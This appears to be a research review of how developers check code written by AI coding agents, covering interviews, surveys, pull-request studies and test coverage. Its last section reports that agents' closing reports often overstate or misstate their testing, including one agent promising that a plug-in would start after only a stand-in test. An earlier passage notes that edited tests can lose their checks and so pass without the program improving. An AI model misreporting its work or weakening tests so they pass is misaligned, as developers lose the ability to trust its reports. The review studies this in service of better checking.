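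One participant would not rely on tests alone for serious work. He read and approved every line, because colleagues would need him to explain exactly how the code worked before they could connect it to theirs. Even a perfect test suite would not have given him that knowledge. Another said that an agent's changes to an existing system could need stricter review than a person's. Participants were more relaxed about prototypes, and one was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demo.

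Several participants said the shortcut is only as reliable as the tests. One of them said that people or AI could write the tests, but people must review them and take full responsibility for them. In his view, if the specification captured exactly what the product manager or designer wanted, and good tests covered it, nobody would need to look at the code. When requirements changed, the team would update the tests and have the AI write the program again.

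Under this proposal, reviewers would check the tests instead of the code, and Kaufman and Murali's experiment suggests that they would miss some of the errors in the tests too.

Rewriting the program each time also risks breaking behavior that the tests don't check, because no practical test suite covers every input. Suppose the first version of a median function correctly returns 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4], but every test uses a list of odd length. A rewritten version could return 3 and still pass, whereas keeping the old code would preserve the correct answer.

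Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the shortcuts as imperfect but necessary for a good enough review, rather than as laziness. In their view, agents do too much, too quickly, for anyone to follow all of it, so developers have to limit what they check. Two of the researchers disagreed at first, one seeing the shortcuts as risky and the other as ways of coping. They settled on the final description after going back to the interviews to look at people's motives.

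The interviews support this explanation of why people take shortcuts. They cannot show whether any shortcut catches enough errors, because the researchers did not examine the code that participants had accepted. The researchers leave open which shortcuts are worth keeping. The participant who read every line shows that a developer could avoid the shortcuts when handing over small tasks. That would be much harder with an agent that works for hours and changes dozens of files.

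### What reviewers say they need

Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries how they decide whether to approve a pull request. Nearly half had reviewed more than 40 pull requests they considered AI-written. Each person answered matching questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI.

| Reviewers' answers | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
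| **What most often convinces them to approve (one answer)** | | |
| Tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| They can reason through all critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| The explanation that comes with the change | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| **How they check difficult logic (any number of answers)** | | |
| Run or inspect the tests | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Work through the logic in their heads | 56.4% | 46.2% |
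| Rewrite some of the logic | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| **What makes them stop a review (up to two answers)** | | |
| Missing or weak tests | 47.7% | 46.9% |

Tests were the most common reason reviewers gave for approving human-written changes, but their own reasoning was by far the most common for AI-written ones. Forty-four people switched from tests to reasoning when the change was AI-written, six switched the other way, and half of all respondents gave the same answer for both.

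Reviewers still wanted tests, but fewer considered them enough. More reviewers ran or inspected the tests when the code came from an AI, and missing tests stopped about as many reviews as before.

If the tests cover the risky behaviour, it isn't obvious why it should matter who wrote the code. The answer option did not specify who wrote the tests, so respondents may have assumed that the AI wrote them too, and doubted that they covered what they appeared to cover. Among the 158 people who described AI-written changes as harder to approve, 25 mentioned weak or misleading evidence, such as shallow tests. More of them, 64, said that the AI lacked knowledge of the project or its field, so they had to check whether the change fitted.

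More reviewers named their own reasoning as decisive for AI-written code, yet fewer said they worked through its logic in their heads. Some may reason by running tests or rewriting part of the code. Others may have chosen "my own reasoning" because it sounds like what a responsible reviewer would say.

In the survey, only 15.0% said they trusted the AI's output if the tests passed, an option close to the shortcut from the interviews. Rahman and colleagues compare this with the 52.6% who said they trusted a human author's reasoning, but the two options describe different things, so authorship alone may not explain the gap.

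### Reading the tests an AI wrote

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports further answers from the same 239 people, so it cannot independently confirm these results, but it describes reviewers' practices in more detail. When asked which review practices they had adopted or dropped since AI-written changes became common, 125 of the 200 people who gave a substantive answer described more active checking, such as inspecting tests, running the code on their own machines and looking for edge cases.

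One reviewer used to glance over added tests but now gives them "maximum scrutiny". This reviewer complained of invented test data, missed edge cases and tautological tests, which repeat the code's own logic and so cannot show that it is wrong. A tautological test of the faulty median function might look like this:

```python
def test_median():
    for xs in ([3, 1, 2], [5], [1, 2, 3, 4]):
        assert median(xs) == sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]
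```

The test includes a list of even length and runs every line of the function. But it calculates the expected answer with the same formula as the function, so both give 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] and the test passes. A reviewer who looked only at the inputs or a code coverage report would have no reason to doubt the test. Someone who read the assertion could see the repeated formula in seconds.

Two-thirds of respondents (66.5%) wanted the tests or other automated checks to pass before they reviewed an AI-written change. This saves them from reading code that plainly doesn't work. But because every change they then read has already passed, a pass doesn't help them tell those changes apart.

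The survey asked respondents which team rule they would change to handle AI-written work better, and 57 of 171 usable answers called for evidence suited to the kind of change being made. For a change to a database's structure, for example, that could mean a trial run and a plan for undoing the change. An agent can satisfy a general requirement for tests by writing many shallow ones, but it is harder to produce a specific piece of evidence without addressing the risk.

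The survey's design may have exaggerated the contrast between human and AI authors. Questions about human-written changes always came first, with the matching questions about AI-written changes on the same page, which may have encouraged respondents to answer them differently. Some may also have compared a careful change by a colleague they knew with a careless AI-written one from a stranger. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn and by emailing developers from established open-source projects, and people with strong opinions about AI-written code were probably more likely to reply.

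### Researchers who program

Formal testing and review are much less common among scientists who write their own code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* analyses 527 written accounts of using an AI tool for research programming, nearly all from people at American universities. The accounts date from the same two months as the interviews with agent users, but most respondents relied on ChatGPT, and only seven named the coding agent Claude Code as their main tool.

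Running the code was by far the most common check. Of the 506 classifiable accounts, 14 mentioned a test suite and 10 mentioned review by another person. The figure for tests is probably too low, because the researchers counted phrases such as "I tested it" as running the code unless the writer clearly meant a test suite. Elsewhere in the survey, 28.7% of these respondents said they regularly used unit tests. Many of the tasks, such as changing the colours of a chart, did not need a test suite.

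Some respondents devised good checks of their own. One made two small data files for which the right answer was easy to work out, and ran the code on both. Another needed a function with "heavy math that I didn't fully understand", and checked only that it returned the expected results. The second check resembles the interviewee's proposal to ignore the code, but for a single function, and it depends just as heavily on which test cases are chosen and where the expected results come from.

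Respondents also rated how confident they were that they could evaluate the AI's output. The checks they reported did not predict this rating. Its correlation with the number of different checks was 0.05, and given the sample size, the true value is probably between −0.04 and 0.14. The rating correlated more strongly with respondents' confidence in the tool (0.33) and in their own ability to do the task without it (0.30).

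Brief answers could hide part of the relationship, since someone who wrote only "I ran it" may also have compared the output with known values. The researchers suggest that trust in the tool may partly replace checking. Either way, the result provides little evidence about tests in particular, because the comparison of individual checks covered only the five most common ones, and 14 accounts are too few to show whether people who used a test suite were more confident. A colleague who hears that someone is confident in AI-written code should still ask what that person checked.

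### Why the interviews and surveys differ

Some agent users let passing tests replace reading the code, while most of the reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey name something other than tests as the evidence they need for AI-written code. Both findings can be true because the interviewer asked agent users how they work and could follow up on their answers, while the survey asked reviewers what evidence most often convinces them. A reviewer can sincerely hold a standard and not meet it on a busy day. Even in the survey, nearly a quarter of respondents said tests were enough.

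The two groups also had different tasks. The interviewees were mostly checking their own agents' work, whereas the survey asked about reviewing pull requests, which other people usually submit. A developer may rely on the tests because a colleague will review the change later, and the colleague may assume that the developer has already read it.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analyses practitioners' blog posts and Reddit threads about code review, partly using language models. According to these accounts, suspicion of AI-written code makes reviewers read more closely, while a heavy workload and polished-looking code make them read less closely. The posts record opinions rather than observed reviews, and AI may have written some of them.

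An industry survey gives a rough idea of how often developers rely mainly on test results. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by the publisher LeadDev. In that survey, 82% said that developers manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests, so "manually reviewed" evidently covers a wide range of effort. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits from the impression that human reviewers cannot keep up.

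None of these samples represents developers in general. The interviewees were heavy users, most of them at companies that could afford generous access to agents, and the scientists mainly used chat tools. All the results also depend on people's own accounts of how careful they were, whereas pull-request records at least show which changes they merged.

Developers' descriptions of how they check code can be honest and still mislead. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who missed a silent defect had often kept checking after the tests passed, but only in a general way. They could truthfully have said in a survey that they did not rely on the tests alone.

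## What pull-request records show about tests and review

Pull-request records show what reviewers merged, how long it took and where they commented, regardless of the standards they say they apply. For agents' work, the main source is AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) used it in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* to compare pull requests with and without tests.

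### Merge rates with and without tests

The sample has 33,596 pull requests from five agents, mostly opened between January and July 2025, in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. A pull request counted as having tests if it added or changed at least one test file. The share with tests rose from 31% in January to 52% in July, but the January figure covers only Devin, whose share with tests stayed near a third. Most of the rise came from Codex, which opened about two-thirds of all pull requests.

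The table covers the 31,284 pull requests that had closed. Each cell gives the figure without tests first, then with tests.

| Agent | Median lines changed | Median hours until closed | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 183 / 1,736 | 1.03 / 4.15 | 70.6% / 72.1% |
| Codex | 39 / 133 | 0.03 / 0.01 | 86.2% / 85.2% |
| Copilot | 49 / 323 | 5.51 / 24.09 | 53.8% / 56.8% |
| Cursor | 139 / 852 | 0.56 / 7.04 | 75.6% / 71.6% |
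| Devin | 78 / 335 | 3.43 / 38.72 | 60.6% / 44.1% |

For every agent except Devin, the merge rates with and without tests are within 4 percentage points of each other. Reviewers may still favor changes with tests, but size could hide the effect, because changes with tests are much larger and reviewers may be warier of large changes. Suppose reviewers merge 80% of small changes and 60% of large ones when there are no tests, and tests raise both rates by 10 points. If 80% of the changes without tests are small, reviewers merge 76% of them. If only 30% of the changes with tests are small, reviewers also merge 76% of those, even though tests improved the chances of each one.

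Review can also lead to tests. For the four agents other than Codex, between 29% and 39% of the pull requests with tests had changes to additional test files after the initial submission. Reviewers may have requested some of these changes, in which case the tests are partly a sign that someone reviewed the code closely.

Similar merge rates don't show that reviewers trust tests either. Haque and colleagues did not measure whether the tests passed or how good they were, and some pull requests probably had no review on GitHub. The median Codex pull request with tests closed in about 36 seconds, too short a time to read 133 changed lines, so any review must have happened before the developer opened the pull request.

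Merging is a weak sign of quality for other reasons too. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, examined 717 of the agents' pull requests by hand. In 79.1% of the 364 merged ones, they found no revisions prompted by reviewer feedback and no corrections by a reviewer. Only 35.7% of the 353 rejected ones had clearly failed on technical grounds. Most of the others were duplicates, had gone stale, or had been closed without a visible reason.

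### What merged changes did when researchers ran them

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 changes in which an agent tried to make a program faster. Projects merged 57% of the changes that had closed, and were no more likely to merge those that came with tests. A project's history with agents mattered much more. Projects that had previously merged at most 40% of agents' pull requests accepted 33% of these changes, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%.

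The researchers then ran 30 merged changes, all of which included changes to tests. Eighteen met their criterion for delivering the promised improvement, three fell short of the claim, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Ordinary tests would not reveal these failures, because a slow program can return the same answers as a fast one. More worryingly, 14 of the 30 changed what the program did on inputs that the tests did not cover, which shows that a change can pass its tests and be approved while still doing something that nobody checked. Some of those differences may be harmless, and the researchers did not run a matching set of merged changes without tests.

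Merge rates don't show how people checked a change before merging it. In one merged change in the dataset, Devin cut the running time of a function in the scheduling program Cal.com from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds, and added a test that failed if the function took more than 2 seconds. A maintainer suggested lowering the limit to 1 second, so at least one person had read the test. The project merged the change 1.1 hours after Devin opened it, and nobody reported repeating the speed measurement.

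No published study seems to have followed merged AI-written changes to see whether those with tests needed fewer bug fixes later. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran an automatic code-quality checker on Python projects before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. They conclude that a merge is not a reliable sign of the resulting code's quality. However, such checkers mostly flag questionable coding practices that may never cause a failure.

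A study of later bug fixes would need to compare changes of similar size within the same project, because overall comparisons can mislead. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) analysed 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects. Overall, 60.1% of those with signs of an agent's involvement changed test code, compared with 59.4% of the others. Among pull requests of the same size within the same project, the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times higher for those with signs of an agent's involvement. The overall figures were close because agents did more of their work in projects that test less.

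### Reviewers' attention after automated testing

Review comments are some evidence of where reviewers look. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* compares comments from before and after six large open-source projects adopted GitHub Actions, which can run a project's tests automatically and show the result with the pull request. The projects adopted it between 2019 and 2023, so people probably wrote nearly all the code.

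In pull requests that changed both the program and its tests, reviewers commented on 35.9% of program files and 26.7% of test files, so the odds of a comment were 1.54 times as high for a program file. The researchers tracked this odds ratio over twelve 30-day periods before adoption and twelve after, excluding the 15 days on either side of adoption, and tested for a sudden jump.

Across all six projects, the jump was not statistically significant (p = 0.537). Without the code editor VSCode, the odds ratio rose by a factor of about 1.39 (p = 0.007), with no clear trend afterwards. If comments on program files stayed the same, a jump of that size would reduce the share of test files with comments from about 27% to 21%.

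The reason to exclude VSCode was that only 236 of its 24,796 review comments were about tests, but the researchers made that choice after seeing how much the project differed from the rest. The estimate with VSCode included was similar, a factor of 1.33, but much less certain. Together, the results suggest a moderate shift in some projects rather than a general effect of automated testing.

Results also varied by project. In the data-analysis library Pandas and the data-processing system Spark, the typical share of test files with comments fell after adoption (p < 0.001), and in Spark it kept falling. In Flink, VSCode and TensorFlow, the median was at or near zero before and after, so it had little or no room to fall. The researchers also sorted 770 comments on test code by topic, half from before adoption and half from after. Comments about defects in the tests fell from 28 to 14, but the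 mix of topics did not change significantly (p = 0.184).

Several things other than misplaced trust could explain a decline:

- Automated checks may have caught problems that reviewers used to point out, leaving them with less to say.
- Projects may have paid unusual attention to their tests while preparing for the switch. The researchers themselves suggest this.
- Many projects on GitHub moved to the service from an older one that already ran their tests, so the adoption date may not be when reviewers first saw automatic results.
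- Reviewers may have read the tests without commenting.

Even if displayed passes caused the shift, the detection rate for silent defects would not necessarily fall. The odds ratio compares attention to tests with attention to the program, and a reviewer who spends less time on tests may spend more on the program. But fewer reviewers would probably notice what the tests leave out, which is how one of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants found a defect. Reviewers also did not start with the program more often after adoption. In pull requests that changed both tests and the program, their first comment was on a test file 25.4% of the time before adoption and 26.0% after.

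### How much of the new code agents' tests run

A passing test suite is evidence about a change only if it runs the changed code. Coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests, and diff coverage counts only the lines that a change adds. Suppose an agent corrects the median function:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    m = len(s) // 2
    if len(s) % 2 == 0:
        return (s[m-1] + s[m]) / 2
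    return s[m]
```

The five lines below the first are new. The project's old test uses only lists of odd length, so it runs four of the new lines, and diff coverage is 80%. Adding a test with [1, 2, 3, 4] raises coverage to 100%.

Full coverage does not make the function correct, because a test can run every line and still assert the wrong answer, as the tautological median test did. A useful test can also leave coverage unchanged. The old test already ran the original function's only line, so asserting that the median of [1, 2, 3, 4] is 2.5 would expose the error without raising coverage. Coverage is good for spotting unchecked code but is weak evidence that the answers are right.

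*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) measured diff coverage for merged pull requests by agents, running each project's tests with and without the agent's test changes. In pull requests that changed both code and tests, the test changes raised average diff coverage from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. The gains came from only 23 of 64 Java pull requests (35.9%) and 136 of 605 Python ones (22.5%).

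The Java figure understates how often agents' tests helped, because many pull requests had no coverage left to gain. Dipongkor and colleagues report that existing tests already covered every new line in 42.2% of cases, which matches 27 of the 64 pull requests. If that count is right, agents' tests raised coverage in 23 of the 37 cases where they could. Among the Python pull requests without a gain, few had full coverage to begin with, and about three-quarters added tests that ran none of the uncovered new lines.

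In Python, existing tests were a poor substitute for new ones. They ran none of the new lines in 64.8% of 1,664 merged pull requests, a sample that includes those where the agent changed no tests. In those cases, a pass gave a reviewer almost no information about whether the new code worked. Error-handling code was especially likely to go untested. The tests never ran 81% of these lines in Python and 86% in Java, though the Java figure comes from only 43 lines. The results cover only the projects that could be built and measured, and the Java ones were smaller than usual.

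These gaps may be no worse than in human work. In the Java projects that Milanese and colleagues could build, tests ran 51.3% of the new lines in pull requests involving agents and 48.1% in those without agents. The difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison covers only pull requests that changed tests.

A test with no assertion can also raise coverage, because it runs the code even though it doesn't check the result. Milanese and colleagues found no explicit check in 6.4% of the tests added with agents' help, compared with 10.6% of the others, although some of these tests may check results in a separate helper function. Edits to existing tests removed all explicit checks in 0.79% of cases with an agent and 0.49% without. Such edits are rare, but they can make a failing test pass without improving the program, so reviewers have good reason to look at changed tests as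 well as new ones.

### How accurately agents report their testing

A developer who does not open the test log relies on the agent's closing message. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with records of what the agents had done. In 162 of the reports (37.2%), at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond what it supported. Most reports make several claims, and the accuracy figures for the paper's automatic detector imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful in one of these ways.

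The paper gives no separate rate for claims about tests. The closest breakdown covers 339 claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported. The agent misreported the outcome of a check in 21 of these cases, and in 56 it treated a real edit or check as proof of more than it showed. For example, one agent tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plug-in would start normally, but the plug-in froze as soon as the user tried it. The breakdown includes only errors that users noticed, so the mix among all errors may be different.

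*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) comes closer to measuring how often agents make unsupported claims about testing. In its benchmark, agents could mark their work as verified. A claim counted as supported only if a relevant check had followed the last change to the code, because a test that passed before the final edit cannot show that the delivered version works. An AI assistant reviewed the records and confirmed unsupported claims in 22 of 510 runs (about 4%) with one set-up and 32 of 510 (about 6%) with another. The much higher figure of 37% counts any unfaithful claim in a report, on any subject.

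An agent can accurately report that its tests passed even when its work is faulty. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents worked through successive programming requests, and each attempt ended at the first failed request. In 184 of 300 such failures, the agent's final test run passed and its closing message claimed success. In 93 of those 184, the final run used the project's own test suite rather than only tests the agent had written. These figures cover only failed work, so they do not show how often work is correct when the final run passes and the agent claims success.

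Yang and colleagues recommend that reports include the conditions of each check and what remains untested. For the plug-in, this would mean stating that it started with the stand-in but nobody had yet tried it with the real program. They have not tested whether such wording changes what developers accept.
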